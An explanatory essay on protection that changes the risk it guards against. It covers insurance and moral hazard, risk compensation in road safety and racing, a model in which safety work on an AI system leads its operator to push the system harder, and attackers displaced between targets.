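# Safety spending that changes the risk it guards against

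## Ordinary insurance, and protection that changes the risk

An endogenous risk is a risk whose probability or size depends on what people do, including how they react to protection against it. Insuring a house against fire barely changes the chance of a fire. Arsenals, missile shields and safety programmes can change the risks they guard against, because other people can see them or profit from them and may then act differently. Those reactions can make the protection worth more or less than the buyer expected, and in bad cases leave the buyer in more danger than before. Insurance economists, conflict theorists and, more recently, researchers who model competition between AI developers have each studied parts of the problem.

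### Pooling and premiums

In an insurance contract, many people each pay a small, certain sum, the premium, and the insurer pays those who suffer a specified loss. Spence and Zeckhauser, in *Insurance, Information, and Individual Action*, describe an agreement to move resources from the people favoured by the "actions of nature" to the people hurt by them, after those actions have become clear. In this account, the contract does not affect nature's actions.

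Suppose a house worth 300,000 has a 1 in 500 chance of burning down in a given year. The expected loss is 600, but the owner will lose either nothing or the full 300,000. An insurer with 100,000 such houses expects 200 fires a year, and if the fires are independent, the actual number will typically differ from that by about 14, or 7%. With only 100 houses, the expected number is 0.2 and the typical deviation is more than twice that, so the insurer would be gambling too. The deviation shrinks relative to the expected number as the insurer covers more houses. This is the law of large numbers, and according to Saylor Academy's *The Insurance Solution and Institutions*, the whole insurance business depends on it. It allows the insurer to charge each owner roughly 600 (the "actuarially fair" premium) plus a loading for costs and profit.

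Pooling works only when losses strike members separately. Loubergé and Dionne (2024), in *Developments in Risk and Insurance Economics*, trace this point to the economist Karl Borch, who showed in 1962 that a pool of cautious people can diversify away individual risks but not "social" risks, which strike the whole economy. Members can only share social risks among themselves, with larger portions going to those who tolerate risk better. Loubergé and Dionne suggest climate risk as a possible example, and war seems to be another.

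In ordinary insurance, losses are many and largely independent, and the premium depends on the expected loss but does not affect it. Doubling the cover on a house does not double the number of fires, at least not through physical causes such as weather and wiring.

### Three ways to prepare for a loss

In *Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection*, Ehrlich and Becker (1972) distinguished three ways to prepare for a loss. Their terms are still used, though two are a little misleading. Market insurance is a contract, such as a fire policy, that pays money after a loss but does not itself prevent it. Self-insurance is spending that makes a loss smaller if it happens. A sprinkler system, for example, does not remove the candles or faulty wiring that could start a fire, but it may confine the fire to one room. Self-protection is spending that makes a loss less likely, as a lightning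 conductor does. Neither self-insurance nor self-protection involves an insurer.

Self-insurance and market insurance are substitutes. As Loubergé and Dionne summarise the result, an owner with generous cover has less reason to pay for sprinklers, since the insurer would collect most of the benefit. With self-protection, the effect of insurance depends on how the premium is set. Insurance can encourage prevention if the insurer charges less to owners who fit a lightning conductor, but it discourages prevention if everyone pays the same.

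Disliking risk is not by itself a sufficient reason to spend more on prevention, even before anybody reacts to the spending. Huber (2022), in *Comparative risk aversion in two periods*, recounts that in the standard one-period models, more risk-averse people buy more self-insurance but do not necessarily buy more self-protection. This is because self-protection makes the worst outcome slightly worse. An owner whose house burns down despite a lightning conductor has lost both the house and the price of the conductor. Huber's own model, in which the spending comes before the possible loss, gives a definite answer only when the probability of loss is small enough, in which case more risk-averse people spend more on self-protection.

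### Defence budgets as insurance premiums

Writers on defence often use the language of insurance. Monk (2012), in *Think of insurance rather than threat*, made the case for this to an Australian audience. He wrote that public argument about whether some country is a "threat" swings between hyperbole and lazy scepticism. Talking about insurance instead would raise better questions: what could go wrong, what various levels of protection against each danger would cost, and whether the country is insuring heavily against one danger while ignoring others. People can buy health insurance without proving that they will fall ill, and the best outcome is never to claim.

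The Strategist's *Think about defence spending like this* (2025) extends the comparison with insurance: the defence budget is the premium, military deployments are the payout, and the experts who assess the country's strategic position are the actuaries. It argues that the premium must rise because the risk has risen. One of those experts, the former defence chief Angus Houston, argued for 3% of GDP. The comparison also supports the point that a country has to pay years before the trouble starts. In *Defence spending is like insurance* (2025), the economist Hickson discusses New Zealand's plan to add NZ$9 billion over four years. Hickson uses the comparison to describe a balance between spending too little, which leaves a country unable to respond, and spending too much, which wastes money that voters want for hospitals.

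As a way to talk about budgets this is reasonable. As an account of what the money does, it fails at two points.

Defence differs from ordinary insurance in its payout. The Strategist concedes that defence insurance "pays out not in dollars but in the form of capability". A fire policy can fully compensate a family for the loss of its house, but no one compensates a country for a lost war, and Ihori and McGuire (2008) observe in *National Adversity* that market insurance for entire countries is usually unavailable. Cook and Graham raise another difficulty, which applies to people as much as to states. Ehrlich and Becker developed their theory for goods that a market can value and replace, but many of the things people most want to protect have no perfect substitute at any price.

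In Ehrlich and Becker's terms, an army is a mixture of self-protection and self-insurance, because it may make war less likely and may limit the damage if war comes. Valaitis and Villa (2025), in *Optimal Fiscal Policy under Endogenous Disaster Risk*, build this split into a model of public finance. They call the effect on the probability of war the deterrence motive and the effect on the burden of war the insurance motive (Ehrlich and Becker's self-insurance). The two motives can have opposing effects on defence spending, which treating that spending as a single insurance premium would hide. When Valaitis and Villa remove the insurance motive from the model, so that weapons help to prevent war but no longer reduce its burden, the best level of defence spending rises, because wars have become more costly and prevention is worth more.

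Ihori and McGuire use the example of an island to show how the two kinds of spending interact. Without dikes, the island floods every other year; with 6-foot dikes it floods every sixth year, and with 15-foot dikes every eleventh. The islanders can also stockpile food for flood years. Without dikes, they must set aside the whole stockpile in the one dry year between floods. With the lower dikes they can set aside a fifth of it in each of five dry years, and with the higher dikes a tenth in each of ten. Dikes therefore reduce the amount they must set aside each dry year. Suppose that one ministry manages the food and another the dikes, and that neither counts this benefit. Once the stockpile has made flood years as comfortable as dry years, reducing floods appears to bring no benefit, so the dike ministry builds nothing. Ihori and McGuire call the result self-inflicted moral hazard. In the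 published version of the paper, *National self-insurance and self-protection against adversity*, they attribute it to "myopic bureaucracies". They conclude that governments tend to spend too much on coping with disasters and too little on making them less likely.

In the islanders' story, raising the dikes does not make the sea rise. Similarly, in the single-country analysis, the chance of disaster depends only on the country's own spending. The comparison between armies and insurance also fails here, because a foreign government can notice an army and may respond by dropping a plan of attack or by starting to arm.

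Lyon (2012) came close to this objection in *Reader response*, published the day after Monk's article. He argued that an insurance policy does nothing until disaster strikes, whereas an existing military force affects events every day in peacetime, as nuclear weapons did during the Cold War. He also doubted that calling defence spending insurance settles anything, because the Australian defence paper that Monk criticised could have described the same plan as insurance against a rising China. He added that insurers use statistics to price household fire risk, but nobody has statistics on the transformation of Asia.

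The lack of statistics is a handicap but perhaps not a decisive one, since people have to make decisions about rare events anyway. The peacetime effect is a more basic problem for the comparison with insurance. Lyon had in mind effects that favour the country with the force, but his argument also allows for an army that changes other governments' behaviour for the worse. Hickson ends with the advice that anyone who wants a lower premium should reduce the risk. A homeowner can do that separately from paying the insurer, by clearing dry leaves from the gutter. But a government's "premium" is its spending on the force, which itself affects the risk, so no actuary can work out the right premium from the risk alone.

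### Risks that react to insurance

Insurers also deal with risks that can change once they are insured. They have long worried about moral hazard, which means taking less care because someone else will bear part of the loss. Loubergé and Dionne credit Kenneth Arrow's 1963 article on medical care with bringing the problem to economists' attention.

Suppose that a yearly visit from a chimney sweep costs 50 and halves the chance of fire in the house worth 300,000, from 1 in 500 to 1 in 1,000. The visit reduces the expected loss by 300, so it is worth the money. But an owner with full cover and a fixed premium gains nothing from it and may not bother. If the insurer makes the owner bear 20% of any loss, an arrangement called coinsurance, the visit saves the owner an expected 60, slightly more than it costs. With a deductible, under which the owner bears the first 5,000 of any loss, the expected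 saving is only 5, too little to justify the visit. Alternatively, the insurer can ask for the sweep's receipt and lower the premium by up to 300.

Moral hazard thus gives insurers a reason to sell less than full cover, and Parra and Winter (2023), in *Optimal Insurance Contracts under Moral Hazard*, survey the theory of which form the gap should take. (It is not the only reason. Arrow showed that a buyer who faces a proportional loading does best with a deductible even if nobody's behaviour changes.)

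Carol Heimer named the broader phenomenon "reactive risk" in *Reactive Risk and Rational Action* (1985). A risk is reactive when the probability of loss depends on the policyholder's behaviour, so the insurer faces a strategic problem as well as a statistical one. Heimer studied urban fire insurance, marine insurance and surety bonds, and described how insurers make reactive risks close to fixed again. Deductibles and coinsurance leave part of the loss with the policyholder. Experience rating ties future premiums to past claims. Insurers also rely on safeguards that the policyholder does not control, such as building codes, inspections and the classification societies that certify ships, and they keep revaluing property so that no owner can profit from a fire. Together these devices create what Heimer calls a "community of fate", in which the insurer and the policyholder both want to avoid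 the loss.

Some writers go further and claim that insurance can make people safer than they would be without it. A Cato Institute article argues that insurers turn a vague fear of liability into concrete precautions, and that they often know more about prevention than their customers do. This is a more optimistic version of Ehrlich and Becker's result about premiums. The argument depends on insurers being able to observe and reward precautions, as with the sweep's receipt, and is much weaker where precautions are hard to observe.

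All of these remedies rely on the person whose behaviour changes the risk having signed the contract, so that the insurer can write terms that apply to that person. They no longer apply directly when the reaction comes from an outsider, as it does in cyber insurance. According to *The Dark Side of Insurance*, insurers that pay ransoms for their customers help hackers finance more frequent and more sophisticated attacks, which increase the demand for insurance. The policy is ordinary market insurance, but the hacker is not a party to it, so a deductible gives him no reason to be careful. A foreign army or a commercial rival is also outside the contract.

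### The direct effect and the reaction

A short formula keeps the pieces apart. Let p be the probability of loss, s the amount of protection, and a the behaviour of other people, measured so that a higher a means more danger. The probability depends on both, p(s, a), and a may itself depend on s. The total effect of a little more protection is then

dp/ds = ∂p/∂s + (∂p/∂a)(da/ds)

The direct effect, ∂p/∂s, is the change in risk if everyone else behaves as before. It is negative for protection that works as designed. The reaction, (∂p/∂a)(da/ds), is how much other people's behaviour affects the risk multiplied by how much the protection changes that behaviour.

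Suppose a warehouse hires guards. Each guard makes any given break-in attempt less likely to succeed, which is the direct effect. Guards may also change the number of attempts per year, which is the reaction. Attempts fall if guards discourage thieves, which adds to the benefit, but rise if guards convince thieves that the warehouse must hold something valuable, which reduces it. If the effect of the extra attempts is larger than the direct effect, the guards raise the risk of theft. A fire policy has almost no direct effect or reaction, apart from moral hazard. The dikes on Ihori and McGuire's island have a direct effect but no reaction.

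The formula describes small changes. For a whole purchase, it is easier to use a single number, the response factor. Other people's reactions multiply the risk left after protection by this factor. A factor of 1 means that nobody reacts, a factor below 1 means that reactions lower the risk, and a factor above 1 means that they raise it.

Suppose a loss of 100 has a probability of 10%, and protection costing 2 cuts it to 6% if nobody reacts. Without protection, the expected loss is 10. With protection, the expected loss is 6 times the response factor, and the buyer has also spent 2.

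| Response factor | Probability of loss | Expected loss plus cost of protection | Gain compared with no protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 6% | 8 | 2 |
| 1.33 | 8% | 10 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 9% | 11 | −1 |
| 1.67 | 10% | 12 | −2 |
| 2 | 12% | 14 | −4 |

The purchase stops paying for itself above a factor of about 1.33, where 2 + 6 × 1.33 = 10, and raises the risk only above about 1.67, where 6% × 1.67 = 10%. Between those values, the protection reduces the risk by too little to justify its price. At a factor of 1.5, for example, the direct effect lowers the risk by 4 percentage points and the reaction raises it by 3. The risk falls from 10% to 9%, so a buyer who looked only at whether it had fallen would wrongly consider the purchase a success.

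Both thresholds rise as the protection becomes more effective. If the same 2 had bought a cut to 2% instead of 6%, the purchase would be worthwhile up to a factor of 4 and would backfire only above 5. Even mild reactions can undo a measure that has little direct effect on the risk.

The arithmetic leaves some things out. It counts a loss of 100 as exactly a hundred times as bad as a loss of 1, which is hard to accept if the loss is a war. It also counts only the buyer's losses, although a reaction may land on a neighbour. And the factor is hard to measure, because it compares the risk after everyone has reacted with a figure, the 6%, that nobody ever observes if people do react. Estimating it means finding out who reacts to the protection and by what route. The main routes are these:

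- People who feel safer may take more risk, and people whose losses someone else will bear may take less care.
- Attackers may leave the protected target and turn to a less protected one.
- Rivals may give up an attack that now looks too costly, or they may arm in reply.
- Someone may use tools or knowledge developed for defence in order to attack.
- Other governments or firms may read the spending as evidence of what the buyer intends.
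- Competitors may speed up or slow down when one developer of a technology spends more on safety.
- Partners may join in a measure that works only if they do, or leave the buyer to bear the cost alone.

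## When safer conditions lead people to take more risk

The simplest reaction to protection comes from the people it protects, with no attacker or rival involved. For example, a driver with better brakes may drive faster. Economists now call this risk compensation, or acting more dangerously because a given action has become safer. The idea is older than the economic work on it. Science Serving Society's *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* (1991) quotes an argument from the late 1930s that better brakes will not in themselves make driving safer, because the driver soon learns the new stopping distance and keeps the same relative margin.

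Risk compensation resembles moral hazard, except that drivers who wear seat belts still bear their own injuries in full. The belt only makes injury less likely at a given speed. A deductible would therefore not help, because the drivers have not passed their injuries on to anyone. Drivers who use better brakes to get home sooner are also better off by their own standards. Pedestrians are the ones with grounds for complaint, since they face more danger and get no benefit.

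Moral hazard exists on the roads. Cohen and Dehejia (2003), in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, studied the US states from 1970 to 1998, when many of them made insurance compulsory or limited drivers' liability. They found that car insurance increased traffic deaths. Insurance doesn't make a crash less severe, so this is evidence that drivers take less care when they bear less of the cost. It doesn't show how drivers respond when the car itself becomes safer.

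### Peltzman and the safety rules of the 1960s

In the mid to late 1960s the US government required carmakers to fit seat belts, energy-absorbing steering columns, stronger windshields, dual braking systems and padded instrument panels, as Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* recounts. Engineering studies implied that annual highway deaths would be 20% higher without such devices. But the economist Sam Peltzman argued in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975) that offsetting effects were "virtually complete" and that the rules had not reduced highway deaths.

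His explanation was that drivers trade off safety against what he called "driving intensity", which includes speed and thrills. A safer car lets them have more intensity for the same risk. Even a moderate change in driving can cancel the benefit. If 120 people would die without the devices and 100 would die with them and unchanged driving, riskier driving that raises deaths by 20% brings the number back to 120.

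In Chicago Booth's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, Peltzman says he asked a research assistant to estimate what the death rate would have been without seat belts, so that they could measure the benefit, but the assistant could not find one. He came to his explanation afterwards. Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023) quotes the finding Peltzman said he could put forward most confidently, that regulation had not affected the highway death rate. Regulation could have failed to change the overall rate for more than one reason. Peltzman's offsets included both changes in driving and "nonregulatory demand for safety". If many buyers would have paid for belts anyway, a rule requiring belts would save few lives even if nobody drove differently. He did find signs of a shift in danger, with fewer deaths inside cars and more among pedestrians, but only in data that followed the country over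 time.

Critics soon challenged Peltzman's statistics. *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (Robertson, 1977) objected that he had combined deaths that should be kept separate and had used poor proxies for other influences. When Robertson modified the model to address both problems, the results supported the view that regulation had reduced deaths. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated the model with richer data and found little or no offset. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) did find some, but the engineering benefits appeared to "swamp" it. By contrast, *Buckle up or slow down* (Chirinko and Harper, 1993) estimated an offset that was important in size, though the estimate was imprecise.

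The claim that people fully offset safety improvements by taking more risk has not held up well, but studies keep finding that they offset them in part. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) note in *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data* that most earlier tests had found some offsetting behaviour but had relied on aggregate data. Such data make it hard to separate a change in driving from everything else that happened on the roads in the same years.

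### Seat belts and the people outside the car

Seat belts don't protect pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists, so if belts make people drive less carefully, deaths in these groups should rise with belt use. Cohen and Einav used this prediction to test for such compensation in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (2003). They assembled data on belt use in the 50 US states and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997, when every state except New Hampshire passed a general seat belt law.

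A simple comparison of places is misleading here because people are more likely to wear seat belts where the roads are dangerous. Without an adjustment for this, Cohen and Einav's data show more deaths both inside and outside cars where belt use is higher. To correct for it, they compared each state with itself over time and looked only at the changes in belt use that seat belt laws had produced. Laws that let the police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt ("primary enforcement") raised belt use by about 22 percentage points. Laws that allowed a fine only after a stop for another offence raised it by about 11.

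With these corrections, a 1% increase in belt use reduced deaths among car occupants by about 0.13% and had no statistically significant effect on deaths among people outside cars. The 95% interval for the second effect runs from a fall of about 0.28% to a rise of about 0.20%, so the data don't rule out some offset. But only about 5,000 people outside cars were killed each year, compared with roughly 35,000 occupants, so even a 0.20% rise would cancel only about a fifth of the lives saved inside cars.

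One version of the analysis suggests that drivers did compensate, since primary enforcement was associated with about 8 or 9% more deaths outside cars. Cohen and Einav doubt this interpretation because the result disappears when they measure deaths in levels instead of logarithms, but they cannot explain the result. If the increase were real compensation, it too would cancel about a fifth of the lives saved. They also estimated that raising national belt use from 68% to 90% would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, far fewer than the government's figure of 5,536. They attribute this gap to the way the government measured belt use rather than to compensation.

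The finding about occupants has held up over a longer period. *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, a reassessment by Anderson and colleagues (2023), reproduced the original estimates, added 22 years of data and applied a newer statistical method. FORRT's replication atlas entry, *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, reports that primary enforcement was associated with 5 to 9% fewer occupant deaths in the updated estimates.

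Both papers leave a gap. Cohen and Einav measured deaths per mile driven, so they could detect more careless driving but not whether people drove more because they felt safer. This is probably minor for seat belts, since few people take a trip because they have a belt. But when a technology is so dangerous that hardly anyone uses it, increased use could be most of the reaction to making it safer.

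### Racing drivers

Stock car racing removes much of what makes it hard to isolate how drivers respond to safer cars, because the cars are similar, the organisers mandate the safety equipment, and researchers don't have to guess whether drivers wore their belts. Sobel and Nesbit (2007), in *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly*, studied NASCAR, the main American stock car series. Sobel told Insurance Journal (*Auto Safety Backfires at NASCAR, Says Professor*, 2007) that they could in effect watch the same drivers, on the same tracks and in the same weather, respond to changes in their cars' safety.

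In NASCAR data from 1972 to 1993, a 10% improvement in safety led to about 2% more reckless driving, according to Building Speed's *NASCAR Drivers’ Risky Behavior and the Peltzman Effect* (2015). Sobel and Nesbit also examined five long-serving drivers separately and found that they had more accidents as their cars became safer. Total injuries still fell, according to *Safer Cars and NASCAR* (2010). If injuries rise in proportion to reckless driving, the risk after a 10% improvement is 0.90 × 1.02, or about 92% of what it was, so the extra recklessness offset roughly a fifth of the gain.

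Pope and Tollison (2010), in *Rubbin' Is Racin'*, studied a large safety change, the HANS device, which restrains a driver's head and neck in a crash. Sobel and Nesbit's data did not cover its introduction, as Ross (2009) points out in *More Peltzman Effects in NASCAR*. Comparing individual races, Pope and Tollison found more accidents on the track and more risk to spectators and pit crews. The people in the pits had no such device, so counting only injured drivers would leave out this added risk. Drivers seem to have become safer over the period, though other changes may have helped. Building Speed noted in 2015 that the last deaths in NASCAR's top three series were in 2001.

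The least favourable case is Formula One. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* estimates that safety changes between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average, which means that drivers offset the whole safety gain by taking more risk.

Studies of racing drivers are good evidence that people respond to safer conditions by taking more risk, but they are a poor guide to how large the effect is on ordinary roads. Racing drivers win by taking risks, while a commuter gains little by arriving a minute earlier.

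### A model in which safety work backfires

Theory does not settle how much of a safety gain a sensible person would offset by taking more risk. LibreTexts' *Automobile Safety Regulation* gives a simple example in which the driver offsets all of it. The driver chooses an accident risk r, between 0 and 1, which gives a driving intensity of F × r, where F stands for the car's safety features. The driver wants to maximize (1 − r) × F × r. The best choice is r = 1/2 whatever the value of F, so a driver whose car becomes twice as safe drives twice as intensively and faces the same accident risk as before.

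The economist Philip Trammell has shown how compensation can go further and leave people in more danger than before. His running example is a laboratory deploying an AI system, but the algebra fits anyone who operates something that might end in disaster. Other people first do an amount of safety work, S. The operator then decides how far to push the system, C, which covers both how powerful it is and how widely people use it. The probability of avoiding disaster is

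P = e^(−C/S)

At C = 0 survival is certain. Pushing harder lowers the probability, and more safety work raises it for any C above zero.

Disaster gives the operator a payoff of 0, and survival gives C + k. Here k is the value of doing without the system, compared with disaster. It is positive if the operator would rather have no system than a catastrophe, which is presumably the normal case. Making the payoff a straight line in C costs nothing, because Trammell measures C in units of the operator's own satisfaction. The expected payoff is therefore

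e^(−C/S) × (C + k)

To find the best C, take the derivative and set it to zero:

e^(−C/S) × [1 − (C + k)/S] = 0

The first factor is never zero, so the bracket must be, which gives C = S − k. (If S is below k, the operator prefers not to use the system at all, and C = 0.) Putting this choice back into the survival probability gives

P = e^(−(1 − k/S))

As S grows, k/S shrinks and survival becomes less likely. With k = 1, survival is certain at S = 1, because the system is still too dangerous to use. The probability of survival falls to 61% at S = 2 and 47% at S = 4, and approaches 37% as S grows without limit.

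A small increase in C raises the payoff from survival at a proportional rate of 1/(C + k) and lowers the chance of survival at a proportional rate of 1/S. The operator raises C until the two rates are equal, so doubling S leads the operator to double C + k. If k is 1 and S goes from 2 to 4, C + k also goes from 2 to 4, so C goes from 1 to 3. C triples while safety work only doubles, so C/S rises and survival becomes less likely.

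If k were 0, C would rise in proportion to S and survival would stay at 37%, much as in the driving example. If k were negative, meaning the operator thought life without the system was worse than disaster, safety work would raise survival. Surprisingly, safety work backfires when the operator has more to lose, because such an operator holds back the most at first and so has the most restraint to give up.

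The operator can take more risk without making a mistake. With k = 1, its expected payoff rises from 1.2 at S = 2 to 1.9 at S = 4, even though disaster becomes more likely. People who care only about avoiding disaster, or who would be harmed by it without sharing in the gains, have reason to object.

### What happens when use has a ceiling

So far, the operator could always gain by raising C further. Suppose instead that raising C above 3 brings no benefit. The operator's choices stay the same until S reaches 4, where the operator would choose C = 3 even without this limit. Beyond that point, the operator no longer raises C in response to added safety, so further safety work has its full direct effect.

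| Safety work S | C without a ceiling | Survival | C with a ceiling of 3 | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 1 | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 3 | 47% |
| 6 | 5 | 43% | 3 | 61% |
| 10 | 9 | 41% | 3 | 74% |
| 30 | 29 | 38% | 3 | 90% |

With the ceiling, survival first falls and then rises as safety work increases. Early safety work makes an unusable system usable, which creates a new danger, and only later work makes the system safe.

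Trammell illustrates this with aviation. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, almost nobody would fly, and there would be fewer crashes than there are now. Early safety improvements therefore led to more crashes by encouraging people to fly. Once flying was common, further improvements greatly reduced the chance of a crash per flight. Airlines had little reason to offset those improvements by taking more risks, because ignoring safety would give passengers little more than a slightly cheaper ticket and a few minutes saved by skipping the safety video.

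The example fits the model loosely, because its first half is about the total number of crashes and its second half is about the risk of each flight. A world with many flights can have a low risk per flight and still have more crashes than a world with no flights. The mechanism is still plausible, and a study of deaths per mile would miss it.

Compensation should therefore be large where fear of an accident keeps use far below what people would otherwise want. Trammell suggests heroin as an example. It kills fewer people than alcohol, apparently because its dangers keep most people away, and a version exactly as safe as alcohol might eventually kill more people than alcohol does. Compensation should be small where people already do nearly as much as they would if there were no danger, as in ordinary driving and especially flying. Racing drivers are further from that level, since a little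 more speed can decide a race.

The driving evidence fits this ordering, but it does not support the stronger claim that compensation more than cancels the safety gain. Sobel and Nesbit found that drivers offset much less than the full gain in a sport where the model would predict a strong response, and even the Formula One estimate is no more than a full offset. Trammell himself thinks compensation is probably only partial in most cases, because efforts to make things safer usually seem to work when someone measures them.

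The effect of a safety improvement also depends on how quickly the operator reacts. Suppose S rises from 2 to 4 while the operator is still at C = 1. Survival improves from 61% to 78%, and falls to 47% only when the operator has moved to C = 3. The reaction multiplies the remaining risk of 22% by a response factor of about 2.4. A slow reaction keeps the people exposed safer for longer, but it can also mislead researchers, who will credit the safety work with a gain that later disappears if they end their study too early.

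### How much depends on the assumptions

In the table, C rises one for one with safety work and then stops too abruptly at its ceiling, since making planes 1% safer would presumably still make pilots slightly less careful. Trammell fixes this by letting the benefits of pushing further level off gradually. Gaining the last bit of benefit then takes a large increase in speed or power, which greatly increases the danger, so the operator always stays slightly below the maximum. The U-shape remains, but its bottom is rounded.

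The form of the survival function matters more. One objection to e^(−C/S) is that it makes any C above zero dangerous, while many technologies are practically harmless in modest use. The alternative P = 1 − C²/S is nearly flat for small C. With k = 1, more safety work still lowers survival, but by much less than under e^(−C/S). Survival falls from 89% at S = 1 to 80% at S = 5, and never drops below two-thirds.

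Trammell's results do not quite carry over to his alternative formula, P = S/(C + S), although he says they do. With this formula, the expected payoff is S(C + k)/(C + S), which keeps rising with C whenever S is greater than k. Without a ceiling on C, the operator therefore has no best choice and keeps raising C. With a ceiling of 3 and k = 1, the U-shape returns in a harsher form, with survival dropping from 100% to 25% as S passes 1 and recovering to 75% at S = 9.

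These functions all produce this result because more safety work lets the operator raise C further at the same risk, which encourages a higher C. Some safety work does not have this effect. Suppose that S = 2 and k = 1, so that the operator chooses C = 1 and survives with probability 61%. A measure that raises survival to 80% at C = 1, and leaves it unchanged at every other level, gives the operator no reason to raise C, so all of the gain in safety remains. Trammell argues that the benefit of safety work must grow with C over at least some range, because survival at C = 0 is already certain. But it need not keep growing, and the operator's choice may fall in a range where it shrinks.

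The model also leaves out the operator's own precautions. If the operator does less safety work because outsiders do some, that is a further loss, and it can occur even if C does not change.

Everything above assumed that the operator knew the true odds, so compensation can matter even when people do not overestimate how safe they have become. Overconfidence makes the outcome worse but does not necessarily change the direction of the effect. An operator who always believes that twice as much safety work has been done as really has will choose C = 2S − k. With k = 1, survival is then 37% at S = 1, 22% at S = 2 and 17% at S = 4.

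A safety improvement does more good when people underrate it than when they overrate it, because they take less extra risk in response. When k = 0, an operator with correct beliefs takes just enough extra risk to cancel any safety work. If the operator thinks that safety grows with the square of S, doubling S from 1 to 2 cuts survival from 37% to 14%. If the operator thinks that it grows only with the square root of S, quadrupling S from 1 to 4 raises survival from 37% to 61%.

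People's beliefs about a danger can also change temporarily while the danger itself stays much the same. In 1967 Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right. Building Speed recounts that car insurance claims fell by 40% for six weeks, presumably because the unfamiliar road made drivers careful, and then returned to normal. Within two years, deaths had also returned to their old level.

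## When attackers turn to other targets

Thieves, terrorists and hackers, unlike drivers who respond to a safer car, intend harm and can choose their targets. A guard outside one shop may well send a burglar to the shop next door, whereas strengthening one roof does not make a storm hit the next house harder. An attacker's move from a protected target to a less protected one is called displacement.

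Suppose an attacker can carry out one attack and must choose between two identical office buildings, A and B. An attack on an unguarded building succeeds half the time and causes a loss of 100. With no reason to prefer either building, the attacker picks at random, so each owner faces an expected loss of 25. Guards at A would cut the chance of success there to 20%. If the attacker can see them, he goes to B. A's expected loss falls from 25 to 0, B's rises from 25 to 50, and the total stays at 50.

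If the attacker had kept tossing his coin, the guards would have cut the total to 35. The response factor is therefore about 1.4 for the two owners together, but 0 for A's owner, who benefits by more than the guards' direct effect.

B's owner now has a strong reason to hire guards too. If guards cost 18 per building, expected losses plus the cost of guards are as follows:

| | Owner of A | Owner of B | Total |
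|---|---|---|---|
| No guards | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| Guards at A only | 18 | 50 | 68 |
| Guards at both | 28 | 28 | 56 |

Each owner is better off hiring guards whatever the other does, but when both hire them, both end up worse off than if neither had. Guarding both buildings lowers each owner's expected loss from 25 to 10, so it benefits the pair only if guards cost less than 15 per building. An owner deciding alone, however, would pay up to 25.

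Displacement does less damage when the second target is a poor substitute. Suppose that destroying B means a loss of 60 for its owner and a gain of 60 for the attacker. With no guards, he attacks A because his expected gain is 50 there and 30 at B. Guards at A lower his expected gain there to 20, so he moves to B, and the total expected loss falls from 50 to 30. If mounting an attack costs him 35, guarding A deters him from attacking either target.

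The total falls here because the attacker and the owners rank the buildings the same way. If B were a crowded station whose destruction would be a loss of 150 to the public, but the attacker still valued it at 60, guarding A would raise the expected loss from 50 to 75.

### A model of terrorism

Lakdawalla and Zanjani (2002), in *Insurance, Self-Protection, and the Economics of Terrorism*, modeled a general version of this problem after the September 11 attacks, when the price of terrorism insurance soared. In their model, a terrorist group divides its resources among several targets. Spending more on attacking a target raises the chance of success there, with diminishing returns. Protecting the target lowers that chance and makes the group's spending there less effective.

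An attacking group does best when one more unit of resources would add the same chance of success at every target. If one target hires guards, a unit used there achieves less than a unit used elsewhere, so the group shifts resources to other targets until the returns are equal again. If the group's total resources are fixed, every other target becomes more dangerous.

For example, suppose the chance of success is √r/(10s), where r is what the group spends on a target and s is the target's protection. There are two targets, each with s = 1, and the group has 50 units. It spends 25 on each and succeeds at each with probability 50%. Then protection doubles at one target. If the group did not react, its chance of success there would fall to 25%. But the group moves 15 units to the other target, so its chance falls to 16% at the better-protected target and rises to 63% at the other.

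The expected number of successful attacks falls from 1 to 0.79, so protection still does some good overall. But the group's reaction lowers the protected target's risk by 9 percentage points and raises its neighbour's by 13. For a very small increase in protection, these two changes would cancel out, because the group had already made its returns from the two targets equal. Lakdawalla and Zanjani conclude that, for society's sake, owners should treat terrorism like earthquakes and count only the direct effect of their protection, because an owner who correctly foresees the terrorists' reaction spends too much.

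### Insurance against too much protection

If owners protect themselves too much, moral hazard becomes useful because it leads insured owners to protect themselves less. Lakdawalla and Zanjani argue that this is part of the case for subsidising terrorism insurance. Taxing the excessive protection would be better, but they doubt that a government could identify it. For example, a builder who avoids the city centre may fear terrorists or may just be bad at building high-rises.

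Suppose both owners in the two-office example insure fully at premiums equal to their expected losses, and the government pays 60% of every premium. Guards reduce an owner's full premium by 25 if the other building is unguarded and by 40 if it is guarded. The owner keeps only 40% of that saving, at most 16, which is less than the 18 that guards cost. So neither owner hires guards, and each pays 10 in premiums and 15 in tax, a total of 25 instead of 28.

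If the government paid the same fixed sum towards each policy, owners would keep the whole saving on premiums from hiring guards, so they would go on hiring them. Similarly, in Lakdawalla and Zanjani's model, when insurance is fairly priced, a subsidy discourages protection if it is proportional to the premium but not if it is fixed. Even a proportional subsidy is a second-best remedy, since it also distorts how much insurance people buy.

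The argument holds only if insurance and protection are substitutes, attackers see the protection, and they value a target equally however well defended it is. If a group wanted to show off by beating strong defences, owners would have a reason to look weak.

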